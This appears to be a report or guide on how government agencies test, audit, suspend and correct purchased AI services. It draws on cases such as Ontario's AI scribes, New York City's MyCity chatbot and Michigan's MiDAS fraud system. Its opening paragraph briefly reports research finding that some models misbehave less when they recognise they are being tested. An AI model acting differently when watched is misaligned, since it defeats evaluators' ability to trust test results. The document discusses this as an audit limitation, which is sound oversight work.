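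Black-box testing also has advantages. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), it works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access and measures what the system actually does. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so its disagreement with Casper and colleagues is narrower than it first appears. Its claim that black-box results reflect real use needs qualifying, because researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that some models misbehave less when they recognise a test.

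More recent work has focused on the largest developers. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access to their most capable models. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. The code and the paper both deal mainly with severe dangers such as cyber attacks. Even if an auditor gave a developer the highest rating for these dangers, the hardship service could still lose an employer's letter.

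### Certificates and suppliers' own evidence

An agency that can't inspect a service often relies on documents about it. A system card is a developer's account of its own tests on a model. An ISO 27001 certificate means an outside body has checked how a company manages information security, and a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report gives an accountant's findings on a company's internal controls. An attestation is only the supplier's signed statement that something is true.

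A security certificate is relevant to a service that receives 10,000 people's bank statements every month, and a false attestation may give the agency a claim against the supplier. But none of these documents measures how often a hardship summary leaves out evidence.

The Canadian province of Ontario relied heavily on such documents when it approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes, which turn conversations between doctors and patients into medical notes. Eleven of the 20 submitted no third-party audit report, SOC report or ISO 27001 certificate, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Five were approved even though they hadn't submitted the threat and privacy assessments that the tender required.

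It had also tested the scribes on two simulated conversations. *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that nine of the 20 systems invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details. Every system had some problem with accuracy or completeness. Two conversations are far too few to rank suppliers, since a scribe that fails half the time would still pass both tests one time in four. But they were enough to show that the province needed to test further before approving any supplier.

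Doctors who use the scribes wrote in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that the most important finding was the reliance on suppliers' own information without independent verification. Will Falk, a health consultant, objected that the tests were several years old and that better systems had replaced those tested, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). He may be right that the newer systems are better, but if they have replaced the ones tested, the province's tests are not evidence about the systems doctors now use.

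The responsible ministries replied that doctors must review every note and that there had been no reports of patient harm among some 5,000 doctors using AI scribes, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. This is weak reassurance unless someone measures how many errors the doctors catch, since a patient may never find out that their notes omit a symptom.

The Auditor General of Ontario found a similar weakness in a face-recognition service that checks people's identity online. The test report provided by the supplier used a sample that was too small and did not represent Ontario's population, and the ministry had not addressed these gaps. An agency that receives such a report should check who was in the sample before it looks at the score.

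Ontario's purchase also shows the risk of shared government testing. A shared test can save hundreds of small buyers from running their own, but if it is done badly, its mistakes affect them all. Central testers should publish their test cases, the versions they tested and their error counts, so that each buyer can see what it still has to test. National bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test leading models mostly for security dangers, so agencies have to check the accuracy of benefits work themselves.

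### A trial of third-party assurance

An agency can also hire someone independent to examine the service and how it was built and is used. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) set out a method for this in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They distinguish assurance from an audit, which in their terms usually looks for failures in a finished system. Assurance continues throughout a system's life, covers the process as well as the results, and aims to help the organisation improve.

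The assurer identifies who leads, designs, builds, installs and uses the system, and whom it affects. The next step is to interview these people and collect the data, code, models and documents. The assurer then rates each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for the process and its results. The final report gives the whole system one of four grades:

- inadequate access to perform the evaluation
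- adequate access, but the system falls short of baseline expectations
- the system meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice
- the system meets best practice

The "inadequate access" grade is particularly useful for bought services, because a supplier that shows an assurer only a few documents can't present the result as a pass.

The researchers tried the method on a private firm's document-tagging tool and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. At the agency, which was still testing its tool, they interviewed seven people, including three end-users. One end-user wanted to know how the model affected the people it was meant to help, but had no way to get concrete information. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and staff struggled to recall early decisions.

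An agency would benefit from learning this before launch. But the researchers did not collect the tool's data, documentation or performance results, or interview people in need of housing. The trial therefore shows that interviews can uncover problems in how an agency runs a project, but not whether the tool allocated housing well. On the method's own scale, an assurer with only this evidence would arguably have to choose the "inadequate access" grade.

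Six outside experts found the method broadly sound. Some said it would need changes for products built on another company's model, as the hardship supplier's is, such as a separate role for the integrator. One expert could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" volunteering for third-party assurance. Kim and colleagues accept that the incentives to volunteer are missing and call their evidence exploratory. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, partly funded the work.

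A public buyer can supply the missing incentive by making assurance a condition of the contract. For the hardship service, several agencies could pay one assurer to spend a few days at the supplier's office reading the instructions, length limits and record of changes. The agencies should choose the assurer themselves, because a firm that depends on the supplier for its next job has a reason to be lenient. The assurer should report what it saw and what the supplier withheld.

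### What audit offices have found

Public audit offices can examine an agency without the supplier's cooperation, but they may have no power over a foreign model developer. So far, their AI audits have mostly covered how agencies manage their systems.

Australia's tax office had 43 AI models in use in May 2024, all built in-house. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), the Australian National Audit Office judged the tax office's arrangements for governing AI "partly effective". For 74 per cent of its models, the tax office had not completed the ethics assessments that its own rules required. The auditors found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 models introduced since July 2023, although they saw some monitoring of models that check work-related expense claims.

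The tax office had the code, the data and the engineers, but it wasn't regularly measuring how most of these models performed. A benefits agency that behaved the same way would gain little from deeper access to the hardship service. The tax office agreed to all seven recommendations and planned to have an organisation-wide monitoring system by December 2026. The Australian National Audit Office acknowledges that it still has to build the skills to test how AI tools work in practice.

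The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that three met all the basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The other six had problems ranging from poor control over performance to bias and possible data leaks, and the minister responsible promised immediate action.

In 2024, Dutch government bodies told the Netherlands Court of Audit that they had not assessed the risks of more than half their AI systems. The auditors also warned that these bodies have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. US agencies have a similar incentive to avoid the high-impact label.

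Missing records can prevent an audit as completely as a secret model can. Staff at the US Internal Revenue Service said they had checked the data behind five high-impact uses of AI, but four of the five had no testing documents, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Two had no impact assessment either, ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) adds. At Veterans Affairs, where clinical staff used AI chat tools, inspectors found no way to identify which patient records the tools had helped to write. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reports that the department therefore cannot go back to look for harm.

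### When an agency should choose a model people can inspect

In *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, the campaign group Privacy International asks whether public services are becoming private black boxes. It notes that UK officials describe some arrangements with AI companies as "collaborations" rather than procurement. Without a purchase, an agency may miss its best opportunity to negotiate access.

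A model's opacity is easier to accept when the officer can check the output against something she has. She can compare a summary with the employer's letter even if she knows little about the model. If the supplier's system instead produced a fraud score of 73 out of 100, she would have nothing to compare it with, and the agency might be unable to give reasons that would withstand a legal challenge. An agency should not refuse or stop a payment on the basis of such a score.

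An agency also needs more test cases when a single error could do more harm. If it could tolerate a certain failure at most once in 100,000 cases, it would need about 300,000 test cases without a failure to show that the service met that limit. If a mistake could make someone lose their home or their child and nobody could check the output in time, black-box testing can't provide enough evidence, and the agency should not use the service for that decision.

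The alternative is a model simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short list of rules or a points table. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021), most of the algorithms the Dutch government used in 2021 were fairly simple, including some that made an initial selection of benefit applications.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or income. In her best-known example, a few rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, the secret tool in the *Loomis* case. Defendants can read and dispute such rules, and officials can see at once if someone has entered the wrong number of offences.

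But a points table can't be used to read a four-page letter, and the benefits agency bought the hardship service to read letters. Published rules may also be easier to cheat. And people who can see how a model works may still miss its errors. In a 2021 experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a simple model's workings were worse at spotting its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

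A simpler model may also make more errors, so the choice depends partly on how many of them people can get corrected. Suppose that, in every 1,000 refusals, an opaque service gets 60 wrong and a points table gets 90 wrong. If applicants who can see their points get 40 per cent of the wrong refusals reversed, and those facing the opaque service get only 10 per cent reversed, 54 wrong refusals remain in each case. The points table would be better if it made fewer than 90 errors. An agency loses most of the benefit of publishing its rules if it makes appeals difficult.

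The benefits agency could combine the two approaches. The language model would extract wages, hours and dates from the documents and show where it found each one. The officer would confirm them, and a published rule would determine whether the applicant's income was below the limit. The agency would switch off the service's recommendation and leave questions of judgement to the officer. She would see the yen payslip on her screen beside the figure taken from it. A letter that never reached the model would still be missing from the extracted facts, so she would also need the full list of attachments and time to open them.

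## Suspending a service and correcting past decisions

An agency's tests and officers will miss some faults. When the benefits agency finds one, it has to protect people applying now and then revisit the applications it has already refused.

In this illustrative case, the supplier switches to the new model without telling anyone, and the share of drafts with material errors rises from 6 to 10.5 per cent. The agency has not yet begun its weekly check for changes. Its experts need most of the following month to assess the first month's sample, so the new model has been in use for two months by the time they report the problem.

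### Confirming the fault and limiting the harm

The agency first checks that the alarm is real. A second expert marks part of the sample again, and the agency reruns the fixed test set to confirm that the service itself has got worse.

These checks take several days. Meanwhile, the agency can let payments go ahead and hold back refusal letters, about 100 each working day, because a few days' delay does much less damage than a wrong refusal.

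Once the agency has confirmed the fault, the mildest response is tighter review. Before the switch to the new model, 6 per cent of drafts were faulty and reviewers caught 60 per cent of those, so they missed faults in 2.4 per cent of all drafts. To get back to that figure, reviewers would now have to catch 77 per cent of faulty drafts, which they are unlikely to do without much more time for each case.

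Returning to the previous version is better if the developer still offers it, because the agency already knows its error rate. If the old version is gone, the agency can suspend the service for the applications most at risk of errors. Of the 30 test drafts that got worse, 22 left out something from the later pages of an attachment. If, say, 1,500 of the month's 10,000 applications have long attachments, officers could decide those without the service and avoid nearly three-quarters of the extra errors. Full suspension is the right choice if the agency can't tell which applications are at risk.

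### Who can stop the service, and when

The head of hardship payments should not be the only person who can stop the service, since she may need it to meet her targets. The agency could let either her or the review manager suspend it alone, and require approval from someone outside their team to restart it. The switch should be in the agency's own case system, so that staff can stop the service without waiting for the supplier.

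The agency should agree in advance on what each of them will do:

| Finding | Action | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm that nobody has confirmed | Hold refusal letters and check the sample again | Review manager |
| At least 36 errors in a sample of 400, confirmed on the fixed test set | Return to the previous version, or suspend if it is unavailable | Head of hardship payments or review manager |
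| A refusal sent without an officer's signature, or one applicant's documents in another's draft | Suspend at once | Any manager on duty |

A monthly sample would contain at least 36 errors about 1 per cent of the time if the true error rate were still 6 per cent, and about 85 per cent of the time if it were 10.5 per cent. If the agency has not set a threshold beforehand, managers facing a backlog and an awkward announcement can always find a reason to wait for another month's results.

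### New York City's business chatbot

In New York City, a chatbot stayed in use for almost two years after journalists exposed its faults. The city launched it on Microsoft's cloud platform in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), tests in 2024 found that it told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and told landlords they could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers.

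New York City kept its MyCity chatbot running and told users to double-check its answers, the news site THE CITY (2024) reported. Such a warning leaves the checking to people who asked because they didn't know the rules. The city also corrected some answers, but the New York City Comptroller's audit report on the Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity system (2025) found that the chatbot still gave different answers to the same question.

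The city's technology office claimed that the chatbot was more than 95 per cent accurate. The auditors recalculated the August 2025 figures using every question asked, not just those the office had recorded as prompts, and got between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent. To work, a rule to suspend the chatbot below 93 per cent accuracy would therefore have had to specify which questions to count.

The office and the auditors also disagreed about user ratings. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August 2025, 50 were dissatisfied, which gave the auditors their figure of 71 per cent. The office compared negative ratings with all responses and got about 2 per cent. The auditors rightly objected that users who leave no rating aren't necessarily satisfied, but their own figure covers only the few who chose to leave one.

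The city finally shut down the chatbot because of its cost. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and cited it as an example of waste when explaining a $12 billion budget gap. A member of his transition team had read the journalists' reports. By 4 February the chatbot was offline, and its page read "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to the city's main website. A shopkeeper who had followed the chatbot's advice on tips needed to be told that it was wrong.

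### Deciding cases without the service

Seven officers can review the service's drafts for 10,000 applications a month. Without drafts, each application takes 20 minutes to decide, so the same workload needs about 23 officers. If the agency suspended the service, its seven officers could decide only 3,000 applications a month, and the other 7,000 people would wait. A manager who knows this will hesitate to suspend the service, however clear the threshold is.

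The Australian standard requires agencies to plan how critical systems will keep running during a disruption, which includes testing those plans, according to the Digital Transformation Agency. For hardship payments, the plan should name officers in other teams who know the payment rules and can move across within a day or two. It should also specify which applicants come first, such as those facing eviction. Suspending the service only for the 1,500 applications with long attachments would add about 350 hours of work a month, enough to occupy two or three officers.

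The agency can rehearse a suspension by switching the service off for one small office for a day. It may find that newer officers have never decided a claim without a draft from the service, or that the case system blocks anyone from signing a decision until a draft arrives.

### The look-back

While the fault went unnoticed, the new model drafted 20,000 recommendations. The extra 4.5 percentage points amount to 900 more faulty drafts. If reviewers caught 60 per cent of them, the other 360 made it into signed decisions. Some of those decisions will still be right, because an officer can decide a claim correctly even when the summary contains a wrong date.

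The agency should search for more than those 360. The service's usual 6 per cent error rate would have left another 480 faulty drafts in signed decisions, for a total of 840. An applicant wrongly refused because of the usual kind of error deserves a correction just as much.

Having an expert decide all 20,000 cases again would take about 6,700 hours, or nearly four years of one person's work. The audit trail can shorten this. The version field shows exactly which drafts came from the new model, so the agency doesn't have to add months on either side to be safe. The stored applications show which ones had long attachments:

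| Group | Cases | Faulty drafts in signed decisions | Hours to recheck | Hours for each one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long attachments | 3,000 | About 340 | 1,000 | 3 |
| All others | 17,000 | About 500 | 5,700 | 11 |

The agency would start with the first group. It would also need to recheck the second, which contains more faulty drafts in total, but it can limit that work to refusals. The other people in that group received their money, so a mistake in their favour did them no harm. If a fifth of the group's 17,000 people were refused, rechecking the refusals would take about 1,100 hours.

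Inviting complaints would be much cheaper than reopening cases. The agency would write to everyone it had refused and recheck only the cases of those who replied. But the warehouse worker, for example, couldn't have known that the service had left out her employer's letter, so she might not reply. A better letter would explain the fault, promise a recheck whether or not she replies, and invite her to send anything missing from her file.

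### Michigan's unemployment-fraud findings

Michigan has had to reopen decisions on an even larger scale. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse people of benefit fraud. MiDAS was rule-based automation, not a language model. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* that MiDAS followed fixed "logic trees" and was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

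FAST Enterprises, a software company, adapted its commercial product for the state. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, advised the unemployment agency and managed the project. The agency supplied the rules, so it could have found the faults by reading them.

When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, the system recorded deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even if she also said she had not meant to give false information. MiDAS then issued a demand for repayment with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take tax refunds and wages. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, did not answer a questionnaire posted to her online account after she stopped claiming. The state charged her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

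Some of the mismatches came from averaging. If someone earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost his job, spreading his pay over the 13-week quarter made it look as if he had earned $500 a week while claiming benefits. CSG had recommended averaging where neither the employer nor the claimant gave reliable figures. It had also recommended that an examiner review each MiDAS decision, but the unemployment agency let the system decide many cases alone.

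The unemployment agency later rechecked 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. Staff could use the same logic trees as the computer, so involving a person did not always bring a fresh judgement. In an earlier batch of cases with some staff involvement, averaged wages accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

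*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) gives the often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent. That rate is too high for the review as a whole, but it matches an early batch in which staff confirmed only 1,462 of 22,427 findings, according to Bridge Michigan. A reversal didn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The unemployment agency says that in most reversed cases people had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not intended fraud.

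The review is strong evidence against waiting for complaints before correcting past decisions. According to SBAM, a Michigan business association, appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, while the review overturned 43,928 findings that nobody had appealed. Many claimants learned of the accusation only after the appeal deadline. Those who did get the letters received two different notices with the same title and form number.

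Michigan also kept collecting money after it stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015. By that September, staff had rechecked 7,328 disputed cases and confirmed fraud in only 8 per cent, FOX 17 (2015) reported. Yet the state kept taking money from one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, until July 2016. Its letter about her recheck that October came back undelivered. She later admitted fraud in a court settlement, so she may have owed some of the money, but the state took it before looking at her case again. An agency that suspends a service should also pause any debts and penalties based on the service's past outputs, and try phone and email if a letter comes back.

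The recheck ended in August 2017, two years after the shutdown, and led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. Carr describes claimants who had lost their homes or gone bankrupt in the meantime, harm that the refunds did not make up for. A group of claimants sued in 2015, and the state fought the case until Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they were entitled to compensation. A judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the shutdown. About 3,000 people shared it, receiving an average of roughly $6,700 each before lawyers' fees.

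Claimants had to send in a form by 14 April 2023 to share in the settlement, according to the State of Michigan (2023). Michigan Public (2022) reported that the settlement also covered only people from whom the state had first taken money after a certain date. The 3,000 therefore can't be used to estimate how many people reply to an invitation, but they were a small share of the roughly 40,000 people Carr counts as wrongly accused.

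### Reporting the fault

The benefits agency should send the supplier a few faulty drafts, with names removed, and the dates between which the fault occurred, so that the supplier can look for the technical cause. The agency has to find out for itself why the fault lasted two months. In this case, it lasted that long because the agency had no weekly check and waited a month for its experts' results.

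The Australian standard requires agencies to give each incident a severity level and act to prevent it from happening again. It defines an AI incident by the resulting harm, including harm to health or property, violations of human rights and significant breaches of legal obligations. A wrongful refusal could qualify as an incident because it may breach the agency's legal duties. A faulty draft that an officer corrected would not qualify, because it harmed nobody. The agency should record such drafts too, since busier officers at another agency may miss the same fault.

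In the EU, agencies that use high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to both the provider and the market authorities. New York City passed a law in 2025 to create an office that would assess the city's algorithms and set up a process for complaints and corrective action. The office was due by June 2026, but City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign in July that it existed.

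Public databases spread such lessons slowly. The AI Incident Database includes MiDAS, but the report it carries on the $20 million settlement describes an agreement reached seven years after the shutdown. A housing agency that uses the same supplier as the benefits agency needs to know within days. The supplier should tell all its customers, but it has a commercial reason to play the fault down, so the benefits agency should also publish a short notice of its own:

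> From 1 March to 30 April, the model behind our hardship service often left out evidence from the later pages of long attachments. We are rechecking the refusals from that period. If you use the same supplier, you can check for this problem by taking ten old applications, moving the most important document in each to the end, and comparing the new drafts with the old ones.

The housing agency could run that test in a morning, even though it uses the service for a different kind of claim.
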